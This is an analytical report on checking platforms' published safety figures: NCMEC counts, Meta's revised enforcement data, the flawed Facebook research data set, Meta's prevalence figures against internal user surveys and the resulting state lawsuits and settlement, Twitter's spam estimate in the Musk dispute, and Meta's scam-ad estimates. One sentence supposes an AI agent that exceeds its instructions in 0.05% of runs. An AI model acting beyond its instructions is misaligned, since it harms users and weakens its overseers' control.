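A difference between a company's figure and an outside count does not prove that the company is wrong. Either side may have made a mistake, or the two may be using different definitions. Pornhub explained that it had sent NCMEC the same reports several times out of caution, so its own, lower count may have been closer to the number of actual incidents. Discord's numbers were also well below NCMEC's, but Discord was counting the accounts it reported, not the reports. It disclosed this in the text below a chart titled "H2 2020 NCMEC Reports".

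Whether a platform passes also depends on how large a discrepancy the checker tolerates. Pinterest failed in the first version of the paper because of its 2021 count but passed in the revised version, although its numbers for that year had not changed.

Grimm found that NCMEC's counts tended to be slightly higher than the companies' own. NCMEC's count was higher in 16 pairs, lower in five and equal in six. If higher and lower counts were equally likely, NCMEC's would be higher in at least 16 of the 21 unequal pairs only about 1.3% of the time. Excluding the two large outliers, NCMEC's counts were 1.2% higher on average. Grimm suspects that companies undercount slightly because they want to look safe, while NCMEC has little reason to inflate its numbers. The evidence is weaker than a 1.3% probability would normally indicate, because the pairs come from only seven companies, and a company that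 keeps the same counting method will probably differ from NCMEC in the same direction every year.

A match between a company's count and NCMEC's also doesn't show how much abuse the company failed to detect. Apple, which does not scan for child sexual abuse material, sent NCMEC only 267 reports in 2023. If Apple had published that number, it would presumably have matched NCMEC's exactly.

This comparison did not work for Meta, which files about 85% of all the reports NCMEC receives but publishes the number of photos and videos it acted on rather than the number of reports it filed. Grimm instead used the data files Meta releases each quarter, which contain its current and past enforcement figures, and compared each file with the one before.

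In seven consecutive files, from the third quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2023, Meta changed an average of 3.6% of the figures it had already published. Grimm had good reason to be stricter here, because a company republishing its own numbers should change them only to correct them. The changes were scattered across policy areas and metrics, and in most files some went back almost two years or more. Late corrections might explain changes to the most recent quarter, but probably not all of these. Meta rounds its figures, so smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

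Meta keeps a public log of corrections, but Grimm found no acknowledgment of the changes he had counted. The changes stopped around the time the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms.

The file for the quarter that EY examined contained changes to 27 of the 2,192 figures for earlier quarters, or 1.2%. Grimm concluded that EY's work "clearly wasn't sufficiently thorough". That is a little too strong, because EY's opinion on the calculations covered only the fourth quarter of 2021. The changes do raise doubts about the other half of the opinion, on Meta's controls over preparing the report, because good controls should have either prevented unexplained revisions or produced an explanation.

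### The data set that left out half of US users

The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed that a huge data set Facebook had provided for academic research covered only about half of its US users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. It had given the data to Social Science One, a consortium that arranges access to company data for academics. The data included how often users saw, clicked and shared each link that had been shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. Researchers had been using it for about two years before the omission was revealed. By then, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, at least 110 researchers had received it.

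Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the problem. In August 2021 Facebook published the first edition of its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a list of the most-viewed content in the United States. Giglietto compared the list with the researchers' data set and found that they did not match, Feinberg wrote in the *Independent*. The comparison could not show which was wrong or why, and only Facebook could trace the cause. If the list and the data set had left out the same users, he probably would not have noticed a problem.

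Facebook apologized by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). The company attributed the omission to a technical error and said it had proactively told the affected researchers, but it told them after Giglietto had raised the anomalies.

The error overstated the share of clicks that went to false news, so it does not look like an attempt to flatter Facebook. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. In the flawed data, 10% of clicks in December 2018 went to false news. With all US users included, the share fell to 7%, because the missing users clicked on false news less often.

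Even the corrected share was almost three times too high. In a representative sample of clicks from Facebook collected by the research company Nielsen, 2.5% went to false news. The remaining gap came from including only links with at least 100 public shares. People who see a false story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other content, so false stories pass the threshold more often. This threshold, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, distorted the result more than the hidden error did.

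### The Markup's panel

CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) reported that Facebook had shelved an earlier edition of its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, in which one of the top links was to a news story about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. The company said it had still been adjusting how it counted views. An outside check of published figures can't reveal that a company has held back an unflattering edition.

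The Markup, a news organization, tested the report for the third quarter of 2021 with its own panel of 1,315 Facebook users. Software on the panelists' computers opened Facebook two or three times a day and saved roughly the first 40 posts in each person's feed. This let The Markup count what appeared without asking Facebook for data.

Facebook ranked websites by how many people saw at least one link to them. When The Markup ranked sites the same way using data from its panel, 19 of Facebook's top 20 were among the panel's top 39. The exception was PayPal, which ranked 189th on the panel, probably because people shared PayPal links in private posts that the panel's software did not record. The two lists were broadly similar, but their order matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 means identical order. Still, the comparison was decent evidence that Facebook had ranked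 the sites as it claimed to.

Ranking sites by the number of people reached gives no extra weight to a site that a smaller group sees every day. When The Markup instead counted every appearance of a link, Twitter fell from 4th place to 18th. Links to Twitter reached 784 panelists and appeared about five times for each of them, while links to *The New York Times* reached 628 and appeared about 28 times each. Two conservative sites rose, The Daily Wire from 144th to 9th and Western Journal from 209th to 13th.

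Meta did not dispute the analysis. It replied that the report was meant to show what content reaches the most people, which is a legitimate thing to measure. But Facebook had defended prevalence by arguing that every view of harmful content matters, and for its list of popular content it chose a measure that ignores repeat views.

The panel had weaknesses too. It counted a post several times if the post stayed in someone's feed for several days, and it recorded automated visits rather than people reading. The Markup also made the kind of mistake Grimm looks for. One of its tables shows *The New York Times* falling 14 places when the site is ranked by appearances, but its two rankings show a rise from 10th to 4th.

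### Which faults each check can catch

The checks differ in what they can detect, as four possible faults in a prevalence report illustrate:

| Fault | Experts review the method | Accountants test controls and calculations | Outsiders compare published figures | Outsiders run a panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script applies the wrong weights | Unlikely | Likely | Only if another figure conflicts | Only if the error is large |
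| The data leave out many users | Unlikely without access to the data | Possible | Likely if another release includes them | Possible |
| The measure hides repeated exposure | Likely | No | No | Likely |
| Reviewers misread a rule | Unlikely | No, if labeling is out of scope | No | Only if someone labels the panel's posts |

A panel could, in principle, estimate prevalence independently. At the rate The Markup described, its software would have saved about 12 million post appearances in the quarter, far more than anyone would need to label. The estimate would miss private posts, and labelers would have to apply Meta's rules the way Meta's reviewers do.

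None of the outsiders checked the labels behind a prevalence figure. Doing so would require Meta's cooperation. Checking the flagged views would be quick. If reviewers had labeled a million views and flagged 1,000, an outside team could relabel all 1,000 and find out how many were wrongly flagged. Missed violations would be much harder to find. If the reviewers had missed 100, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged views would contain only about one of them, so the team would have to label far more views or concentrate on the kinds of posts that reviewers most often get wrong.

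## Meta's figure against its own user surveys, and the court cases

Meta also surveyed samples of users about harm they had seen or experienced on its services, but did not publish the results. The shares who reported seeing bullying and hate speech were each more than a hundred times the prevalence Meta had published. State attorneys general obtained the results and cited them in lawsuits that accused Meta of deceiving the public about how safe Instagram and Facebook were.

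### The two surveys

The Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) focused on experiences that break Meta's rules, such as hate speech. The Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) covered a wider range of complaints. In an internal presentation about BEEF, which became a court exhibit in January 2024, Instagram (2024) said that rule-breaking was only one cause of bad experiences and that it wanted a consistent set of questions to track its progress every six months.

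Instagram put the BEEF questions to a random sample of users between June 27 and July 8, 2021. It asked each respondent about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22. As in TRIPS, people could say whether something had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. Anyone who reported an issue from the last seven days got follow-up questions about one such issue, including where on Instagram it happened, how often, and whether they knew the person responsible.

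Of all respondents, 51.6% reported at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. The 22 issues in the survey include seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a photo and the app crashing, so this figure doesn't measure how many users came across harmful content. It also understates how many people had any of the 22 problems, since nobody answered questions about more than five. If the issues were equally common and independent, the share for all 22 would be about 96%. The true share was probably lower than that, because some people run into many problems and others into few.

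Younger users reported more problems. Among those aged 13 to 15, 54.1% reported at least one issue, as did 57.3% of those aged 16 or 17, compared with 31.2% of those aged 45 and over. Instagram asked for age at the end of the survey, so it had ages only for the 67.5% of respondents who finished.

Among people who reported an unwanted sexual advance, 68.6% said it had happened in a direct message, and 93.8% said it came from a stranger. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, filed against Meta in Tennessee state court, 11.9% of all respondents to the survey had received unwanted advances in the past week. Roughly 8% of respondents would therefore have received one in a direct message, and Meta's prevalence figures would have counted none of these because they exclude private messages.

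The survey results changed considerably between drafts. Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, emailed the early results to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the research team later revised the estimated share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances in the past week from 24.4% to 13%. He rightly called the lower number "still shocking". But a revision that large is a good reason to ask for the same information about a survey as about a prevalence figure, including the sample size, response rate and weighting method.

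### The published figures and the survey rates

The states built much of their case on pairs of numbers like these:

| Harm | Prevalence published by Meta | Survey rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment on Instagram, third quarter of 2021 | 0.05–0.06% of views | 28.3% saw someone bully another person, and 8.1% were targets (BEEF) |
| Suicide and self-injury on Instagram, third quarter of 2021 | Less than 0.05% of views | 6.7% saw someone harm themselves or threaten to (BEEF) |
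| Hate speech on Facebook, third quarter of 2020 | 0.10–0.11% of views | 17.6% saw hate speech or discrimination (TRIPS) |

The first two pairs come from Tennessee's complaint. The third comes from a complaint that 33 states filed together in federal court in 2023. Business Insider reported that those states quoted an internal Instagram memo calling TRIPS "our north star", and Social Media Today reported the survey rates, including 19.3% for Instagram. The published figure was for Facebook, so it should be compared only with the Facebook survey rate.

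Instagram ran the BEEF survey around the start of July, so the answers overlap with only the first days of the third quarter. This mismatch probably makes little difference because the numbers are so far apart.

Tennessee argued that a parent who read that bullying made up 0.05–0.06% of views would think it extremely rare on Instagram, while Meta knew from its own survey that more than a quarter of users had seen bullying in the past week. The state quoted internal documents in which Meta directed employees to present prevalence as the most important measure of a healthy online community. It also quoted an employee who wrote in September 2021 that the company was sharing BEEF survey results only in private groups to avoid leaks.

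Tennessee acknowledged that most of the bullying users described did not break Instagram's rules. It objected that parents had no reason to know this, but did not claim that Meta had miscalculated the figure. The complaint wrongly describes prevalence as the percentage of posted content that Meta removes, when it is a share of views. This mistake weakens the state's account of the reports, though it supports the argument that ordinary readers would struggle to interpret them.

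### Converting a share of views into a share of users

Much of the gap between prevalence and the survey rates can come from the difference in denominators. Suppose that 0.05% of views are violating and that each user has 2,000 views a week. If every view has the same chance of being violating, independently of the others, the chance that a user's 2,000 views are all harmless is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 37%. The other 63% of users see at least one violating post. The general formula is:

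share of users with at least one violating view = 1 − (1 − prevalence)ⁿ, where n is the number of views per user

In practice violating views are not independent. Someone who belongs to a hostile group, or who lingers on violent videos and so gets more of them recommended, will see many violating posts while other people see none. Prevalence stays the same, but fewer users are affected. With 2,000 views per user and a prevalence of 0.05%, there is an average of one violating view per user per week, and the share of users who see one depends on how those views are spread:

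| How the violating views are spread | Users who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all users | 63% |
| 80% go to one fifth of users | 37% |
| All go to one tenth of users | 10% |

In the last case, each person in the affected tenth sees about ten violating posts a week. That may be worse than most users seeing one each, but the prevalence figure is the same.

Meta's prevalence samples cannot show which of these cases is closest to reality. On a service with billions of users, almost every sampled view belongs to a different person, so reviewers never see a whole week of anyone's feed. To measure the share of users who see a harm, they would have to label every view by each person sampled. A study of 10,000 users with 2,000 views each would need 20 million labels, whereas a survey needs 10,000 completed questionnaires. A company that wants to know how many people see a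 harm therefore has a practical reason to ask them, even if their answers are less exact than a reviewer's labels.

The same formula can give the number of views at which a prevalence figure would produce the survey rate, if violating views were spread evenly and users noticed all of them. At a prevalence of 0.055%, 28.3% of users would see bullying in a week if each user had about 600 views, or fewer than 90 a day. The hate speech figures would require about 185 views a week, assuming that the TRIPS rate also refers to the past week, and the self-injury figures would require about 140, with prevalence at its upper limit of 0.05%. Many users probably see more posts than this. The survey rates could therefore be this high even if Meta's published figures were accurate, so comparing the two does not by itself show that Meta undercounted violations.

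The same conversion applies to AI systems. If an agent exceeds its instructions in 0.05% of runs, and failures are independent, about 5% of people who start 100 runs a month will experience at least one failure that month.

### Differences in definition and coverage

Even with the same denominator, the surveys and the prevalence figures would not have matched, because they covered different events. To measure witnessed bullying, Instagram asked users whether they had seen anyone insult, threaten, disrespect or exclude another person. A teenager who saw classmates leave a friend out of their plans could truthfully answer yes, even though no post had broken a rule. Instagram also asked about violent images that "bothered" the respondent, so two people who saw the same picture could give different answers.

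Béjar testified that before he left Facebook in 2015, his team found that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as the most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a joke about someone's shoes might be the latest in months of mockery, but a reviewer labeling a sample of posts would mark it as harmless. It would then not count toward prevalence, however well the company drew the sample.

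These findings support Béjar's argument that prevalence misses most of what distresses users. They also support the best defense of Meta's reports, which is that the surveys measure something other than prevalence and so cannot show that Meta's prevalence figures are wrong. A second reviewer can check each label in a prevalence sample against the text of the rule, whereas survey answers depend on memory, on how people understand the question and on who responds. People who had a bad week on Instagram may be more likely to respond, which would push the rates up. A company would also find it hard to enforce a rule against everything that upsets somebody.

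This defense works for insults and exclusion that the rules allow, but not for violations that Meta leaves out of its samples. An adult who sexually harasses a child in a private message is breaking the rules, yet the message cannot affect prevalence. The defense is also weaker when Meta presents the figure as evidence that its services are safe. A figure of 0.05% is a reasonable measure of how much rule-breaking content gets through, but a parent is more likely to want to know how often children get hurt on the service, which a low share of views does not show.

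Béjar proposed that regulators make companies publish survey rates, such as the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances in the quarter, alongside their financial results. He argued that companies act on what they measure, and that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". Publishing both survey rates and prevalence figures would let readers see when the two diverge, as they might after a rule change like Meta's in 2025. Companies would still be producing the survey rates about themselves, so those rates would need outside checks too.

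### The first New Mexico verdict and the Oakland trial

The states did not have to prove that Meta's samples or labels were wrong, because a company can mislead people with an accurate number. Under Tennessee's consumer protection law, as the state described it, a business acts deceptively when its statements or omissions tend to mislead a reasonable consumer.

New Mexico was among the first states to put its claims to a jury. In March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled users about the safety of young people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. After a second phase of the trial, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a state fund for teen mental health and to introduce protections for teenagers in New Mexico. The Indian Express's summary of both decisions does not mention any finding about prevalence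 figures.

The prevalence figures played a larger part in the 33 states' federal case, which 29 of them were still pursuing in 2026. According to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), the states told the court that Meta had promoted one metric about the prevalence of harmful experiences while suppressing an internal survey that conflicted with it. Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

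One of the disputed statements was Zuckerberg's 2021 description of Meta's reporting on the prevalence of harmful content on Facebook as a "model". Meta argued that this was an opinion, protected by the First Amendment. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge wrote that this statement and three others could equally plausibly have been meant to calm consumers' worries about safety and improve the brand's image. That would make the statement commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is misleading. She left the question for trial.

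In her order, the judge did not find that Zuckerberg's statement was misleading. When a company asks for summary judgment, the court has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side. She also noted that neither party had given her the list of statements on which the states based their deception claims, and she declined to rule on any specific statement. In July, she ruled that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey could present evidence that Meta had made false statements about its content moderation, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026).

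The trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Béjar testified that Zuckerberg would start talking about prevalence whenever someone asked him about harm. The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* reports that he told the jury he and his colleagues had found 100 to 400 times as much harm as prevalence captured. The article does not explain how he got this range, but dividing the survey rates by the published figures gives something close to it. The survey rate of 6.7% is at least 134 times the published figure for self-injury, and 28.3% is about 510 times the midpoint of the published range for bullying.

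If Béjar calculated the range this way, it is not a good measure of how much harm prevalence leaves out, because it compares a share of people with a share of views. In the example of 2,000 evenly spread views a week, the same division gives a ratio of more than 1,200, even though prevalence there counts every violating view. A better comparison would judge the same sample of views twice, once for rule-breaking and once for content that users find distressing. Béjar's example to the jury was more persuasive. He described a video of a falling body that cuts off at the last frame. Many people would find it violent and distressing, but he said it did not count toward prevalence.

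The jury also heard about statistics that stayed inside the company. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, reviewed a July 2023 chat in which he had complained that company lawyers removed data from a presentation for senior executives. The data concerned teenagers' exposure to content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Fogu noted in the chat that children were more than twice as likely as adults to be served dangerous content and to experience bullying and harassment. A prevalence figure for all users would not show that difference, even if it were accurate.

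### The August settlement

Meta settled on August 26, eight days after the trial began, so the jury never decided whether its statements about prevalence were deceptive. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It presented the agreement as part of its long-standing support for parents and teenagers, and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

News reports gave different totals for the settlement because they counted different agreements. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* lists $16.7 billion for the child safety case, or up to $17.1 billion with older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica. It gives Meta's own count as about $18 billion, which includes a separate deal with Texas. About $5.3 billion of the total depends on whether competitors accept similar obligations. Meta will pay over ten years, and PBS's *Meta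 reaches $17 billion settlement with states* compares the total with the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the deal before the court had approved it. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, at both sides' request, by entering a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed to. A party that consents to a judgment ordinarily gives up its right to appeal.

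The judgment forbids Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. It is unclear whether this covers a claim that low prevalence makes Instagram safe for teenagers, because prevalence is a measurement and not a safety feature. The states could argue that Meta uses the figure as evidence that its safety features work, but no court has ruled on this.

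Meta must also work with an independent auditor, whom it chooses together with a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote terms that give the auditor access to raw data, internal documents and staff. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor's work ends after the fifth final report.

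This is much deeper access than the academics on Facebook's 2019 advisory group had. But its purpose is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement's terms, and California's summary of those terms lists no requirement to publish survey rates or change how Meta calculates prevalence. An auditor who could inspect the labels behind a prevalence figure may therefore have no reason to.

The settlement sets maximum error rates for detecting users' ages. Within a year, Meta's methods may mistake no more than 7% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 14% of those aged 16 or 17. The limits fall to 5% and 10% in the second year, and an accredited outside organization must test the methods annually. Meta must also certify each year how many accounts of children under 13 it has acted on, and the auditor must check how Meta recorded and totaled them. No comparable requirements apply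 to the reviewers who label content for prevalence, although their error rates can change the published figure substantially.

It is unclear how much the public will learn from the audits. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that summaries of the auditor's findings will be public. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Meta also intends to share data with an independent research foundation, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Researchers could use that data to study how harmful content is distributed among users if it includes what individual users saw over time.

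### The second New Mexico verdict

New Mexico did not join the settlement. In September 2026 another Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled the state's residents. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from up to 87 million Facebook users. The state argued that Meta had also misrepresented how it enforced its hate speech and misinformation policies, for instance by making exceptions for certain users.

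The jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading, including some about hate speech and misinformation. They rejected the claims about Meta's efforts to remove harmful content and about its fact-checking. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. Its lawyers had argued at trial that the state took snippets out of context from statements in which the company admitted its record was not perfect. The judge has not yet set the penalties. The jurors counted more than 43 million violations, and state law allows up to $5,000 for each, so the maximum is about $215 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge can award far less.

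The Indian Express's account of this verdict does not mention prevalence figures either. Of the 2026 rulings, the June order in the federal case came closest to addressing the figures, but it only sent Zuckerberg's description of Meta's reporting to trial, and the trial ended before a verdict. No court in these cases is known to have found that Meta's prevalence figures were inaccurate or that citing them deceived the public.

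## Two disputed estimates: spam accounts at Twitter and scam advertising at Meta

In 2022 a Delaware judge ordered Twitter to hand over the sample behind its published estimate of the share of its users that were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk had agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion and was trying to withdraw, mainly on the grounds that the estimate was wrong. He completed the purchase before the court ruled on the estimate. Three years later, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had estimated how many scam ads it showed its users and how much it earned from them.

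### How Twitter counted users and spam

In its annual report for 2021, Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts had averaged fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU) in the fourth quarter. It warned that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the actual number could be higher.

Twitter counted an account toward mDAU on a given day if it was logged in or otherwise authenticated and used twitter.com, an app that could show ads, or a paid product. Twitter had added paid products to the definition that same quarter. One person with three accounts could count three times. The quarterly figure was the average of the daily totals. It was 217 million for the fourth quarter, so "fewer than 5%" meant fewer than about 10.9 million accounts.

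Twitter estimated its share of spam accounts from a random sample of about 100 mDAU accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked how the estimate worked, Twitter (2022) replied that several trained reviewers examined each account separately. They labeled an account false or spam if it broke any of the company's rules on spam and platform manipulation. Reviewers could see the account's public profile and private data, such as contact information and how and when someone had registered the account. Twitter had left these details out of its annual report because it did not consider them material to investors.

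Outsiders couldn't repeat this exercise because they did not know which accounts counted toward mDAU and could not see the private data. According to Musk, about 70% of mDAU did not publicly tweet or like anything, so they did not appear in the "Firehose", Twitter's stream of public activity. Outsiders could not tell whether a silent account belonged to a quiet reader or to a spammer who hadn't started yet. A phone number shared with 500 other accounts might identify the spammer, but only Twitter could see that. When Twitter agreed to give Musk the Firehose, it told him that the data would be "insufficient to perform the spam analysis" he wanted.

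Twitter also published only an upper limit. The company told the court that its actual estimate varied from quarter to quarter, but investors saw the same "fewer than 5%" each time. Spam could have risen from 1% to 4% of users without any change in the public statement. Meta, by contrast, uses upper limits when it finds too few violations to make an estimate.

### Musk's challenge

Musk signed the merger agreement in April 2022 and met Twitter's executives on May 6, partly to ask how they measured spam. On July 8 he declared the deal terminated, and Twitter sued to make him complete it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022) reproduces Musk's counterclaims with Twitter's answer to each paragraph. No court endorsed either side's account of the spam estimate.

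Musk complained that Twitter's sample of 100 accounts a day was less than 0.00005% of its daily users. Twitter called this an elementary statistical error, and it was right. The precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If 5% of 9,000 sampled accounts are spam, the 95% range runs from about 4.5% to 5.5%. If 10% of daily users had been spam accounts, a random sample of that size would have contained about 900 of them, and the chance of drawing fewer than 450 would have been practically zero.

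Musk's objection to the labeling was stronger. He alleged that reviewers applied "unidentified standards" and relied on gut judgment, which Twitter denied. If 10% of accounts were spam and reviewers missed half of them, they would report 5% however many accounts they sampled. Having several people review each account would not help much if the same disguise fooled them all. The task was also difficult because Twitter's detection systems typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day during or shortly after sign-up, so reviewers had to find the spam accounts those systems had missed.

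Musk's experts made their own estimate using Botometer, a public machine-learning tool that scores how much an account resembles a bot. They applied it to Firehose data from the first week of July and concluded that a third of the visible accounts may have been false or spam. They assumed that all the invisible accounts, about 70% of mDAU, were genuine. A third of the remaining 30% is 10% of mDAU, which they called a conservative floor.

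The floor is reliable only if the one-third figure is, and the Firehose included many accounts outside mDAU. Suppose 20 of every 100 visible accounts were bots outside mDAU. Without them, Botometer would have flagged 13 of the remaining 80 accounts, or about 16%. Applying that share to 30% of mDAU gives 4.9%, just under Twitter's ceiling.

Botometer also did not apply Twitter's rules, which allowed useful bots such as those that report earthquakes. Musk's filing did not give the score above which his experts treated an account as spam, so Twitter could not check their result. Twitter also cited a news report that the tool had scored Musk's own account 4 out of 5, a score that indicates a likely bot.

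Hals (2022) reported that, according to Twitter's lawyer, two other sets of data scientists working for Musk had put the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July. The lawyer told the judge that neither estimate supported Musk's claim that the true figure was "wildly higher" than 5%. Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyzes whether online accounts are authentic, produced the 11% estimate with roughly 80% confidence. Cyabra measured spam and bots as a share of Twitter's total user base, so its figure could exceed 5% without contradicting Twitter's. KVIA reported that many practitioners consider such estimates extremely subjective.

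Musk also objected that, in the first quarter of 2022, Twitter had counted more than 14 million accounts toward mDAU before suspending them later in the quarter. The quarterly mDAU figure, 229 million, is a daily average, so an account suspended after three days would add only three ninetieths of a user to it. Twitter put the total effect at under 1 million, or less than 0.5% of mDAU.

### Bots outside the denominator

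Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security lead, complained that Twitter did not discuss how many spam accounts there were outside mDAU, whereas Musk claimed that there were too many inside it. Zatko's complaint was part of a disclosure that the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid sent to the SEC and other US agencies. News coverage often treated it as support for Musk, but Columbia Journalism Review cited the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who pointed out that Zatko considered Twitter's published estimate correct.

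Suppose 100 million accounts use a platform on a given day and 20 million of them are bots. The company identifies 16 million of the bots and leaves them out of its user count, which falls to 84 million. The 4 million bots it missed make up 4.8% of that count, so the company can truthfully report that bots are less than 5% of its counted users, although they make up 20% of all active accounts.

How much the exclusion matters depends on whether the excluded accounts stay active, since a suspended account can no longer bother anyone. In its answer to Musk, Twitter confirmed that the Firehose contained activity by many accounts outside mDAU. The company did not say how many of those were spam, so the size of the gap that Zatko described remains unknown.

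Advertisers had good reason to care about mDAU because it was meant to count the accounts that could see their ads. The spam share of mDAU was little help to ordinary users, who might want to know how many of the replies they read came from bots. A prevalence figure for views of spam tweets would have served them better because it would have included tweets from accounts that Twitter left out of its user count.

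### What the court ordered and never decided

McCormick (2022), the judge in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, called Musk's data requests "absurdly broad". Read literally, they would have required Twitter to produce trillions of data points. But she ordered the company to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the fourth quarter of 2021, along with documents showing how it had selected them. Because the data were highly sensitive, only an agreed list of Musk's lawyers and data scientists could see them.

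That order made possible a kind of check that nobody outside Meta is known to have made of Meta's prevalence samples. The check would also have been much easier at Twitter than at Meta, because spam accounts were far more common than violating views. If Twitter's reviewers had flagged 450 of the 9,000 accounts while the true number was 900, about one in 19 of the unflagged accounts would have been spam. Relabeling a random 400 of the unflagged accounts would probably have turned up about 20 spam accounts.

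The public never learned what such a check would have found. In a later letter, McCormick postponed deciding whether Twitter also had to produce certain internal notes about the accounts. Musk then completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, according to the complaint in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *X Corp. v. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz* (2023). The Delaware court therefore never decided whether spam was below 5% of mDAU, whether the reviewers' labels were sound, or whether Twitter had misled investors.

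A trial might not have settled the number either. Twitter argued that the merger agreement did not mention spam accounts, and that an error in its SEC filings would release Musk only if it had a "material adverse effect" on the company. If the judge had agreed, she could have ordered Musk to complete the purchase without estimating the amount of spam.

### Meta's internal estimates of scam ads

The Meta documents that Reuters reviewed contained estimates the company had made for its own use. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) cites a December 2024 document estimating that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another document estimated Meta's annual revenue from these ads at about $7 billion.

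Meta had also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from a broader group of ads that included scams and ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and banned medical products. The 10.1% is therefore not an estimate of scam revenue alone.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the estimate included many legitimate ads and that the true share was lower, but he declined to give the new figure. He also said that the documents presented a selective view, and that Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud and scams, which then went ahead.

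Stone's objection is plausible, since any broad search for suspicious ads will catch some honest businesses. But Meta took the estimate seriously enough to set targets with it. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. Meta could have published either the corrected figure or the estimate with a warning about its weaknesses. Because it did neither, outsiders cannot tell whether the "lower" figure is 9% or 2%.

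Meta publicly reported the number of scam ads it had removed. Stone told Reuters that the company had taken down more than 134 million so far in 2025, and Meta later put the total for the year at 159 million. Because this figure counts ads, it can't be compared directly with the 15 billion a day. It can also rise while prevalence falls, as happened on the invented platform.

The internal figure of 15 billion is closer to what a reader would need, because it counts how often people saw these ads, but calculating their share of all ad views also requires the total. Higher-risk scams would have made up 10% of ad views if Meta showed 150 billion ads a day, and 3% if it showed 500 billion.

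Scam ads' share of revenue is a poor measure of their share of views, particularly at Meta. The company banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, hoping to make scam ads less profitable and so less common. Suppose a platform shows 100 ads, of which five are scams, and charges $1 for each legitimate ad and $2 for each scam. Scams then make up 5% of views but 9.5% of revenue. If the higher price drives away some scammers, scam ads' share of views falls, while their share of revenue falls more slowly or even rises.

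Stone also cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. The fall is reasonable evidence of progress, but people may also stop reporting when they see that it achieves nothing. According to a 2023 document, users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The reports were about messages, not ads, but Meta's handling of them gave users a reason to doubt that reporting helps.

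Even a published prevalence figure would have missed many scams if reviewers had followed Meta's rules. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% of them violated its policies. An internal presentation described the rest as breaking "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Those included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at well-known technology companies that the advertisers had nothing to do with. The police chose the examples, so 23% is not a general rate, but the examples show that the rules left out some obvious frauds.

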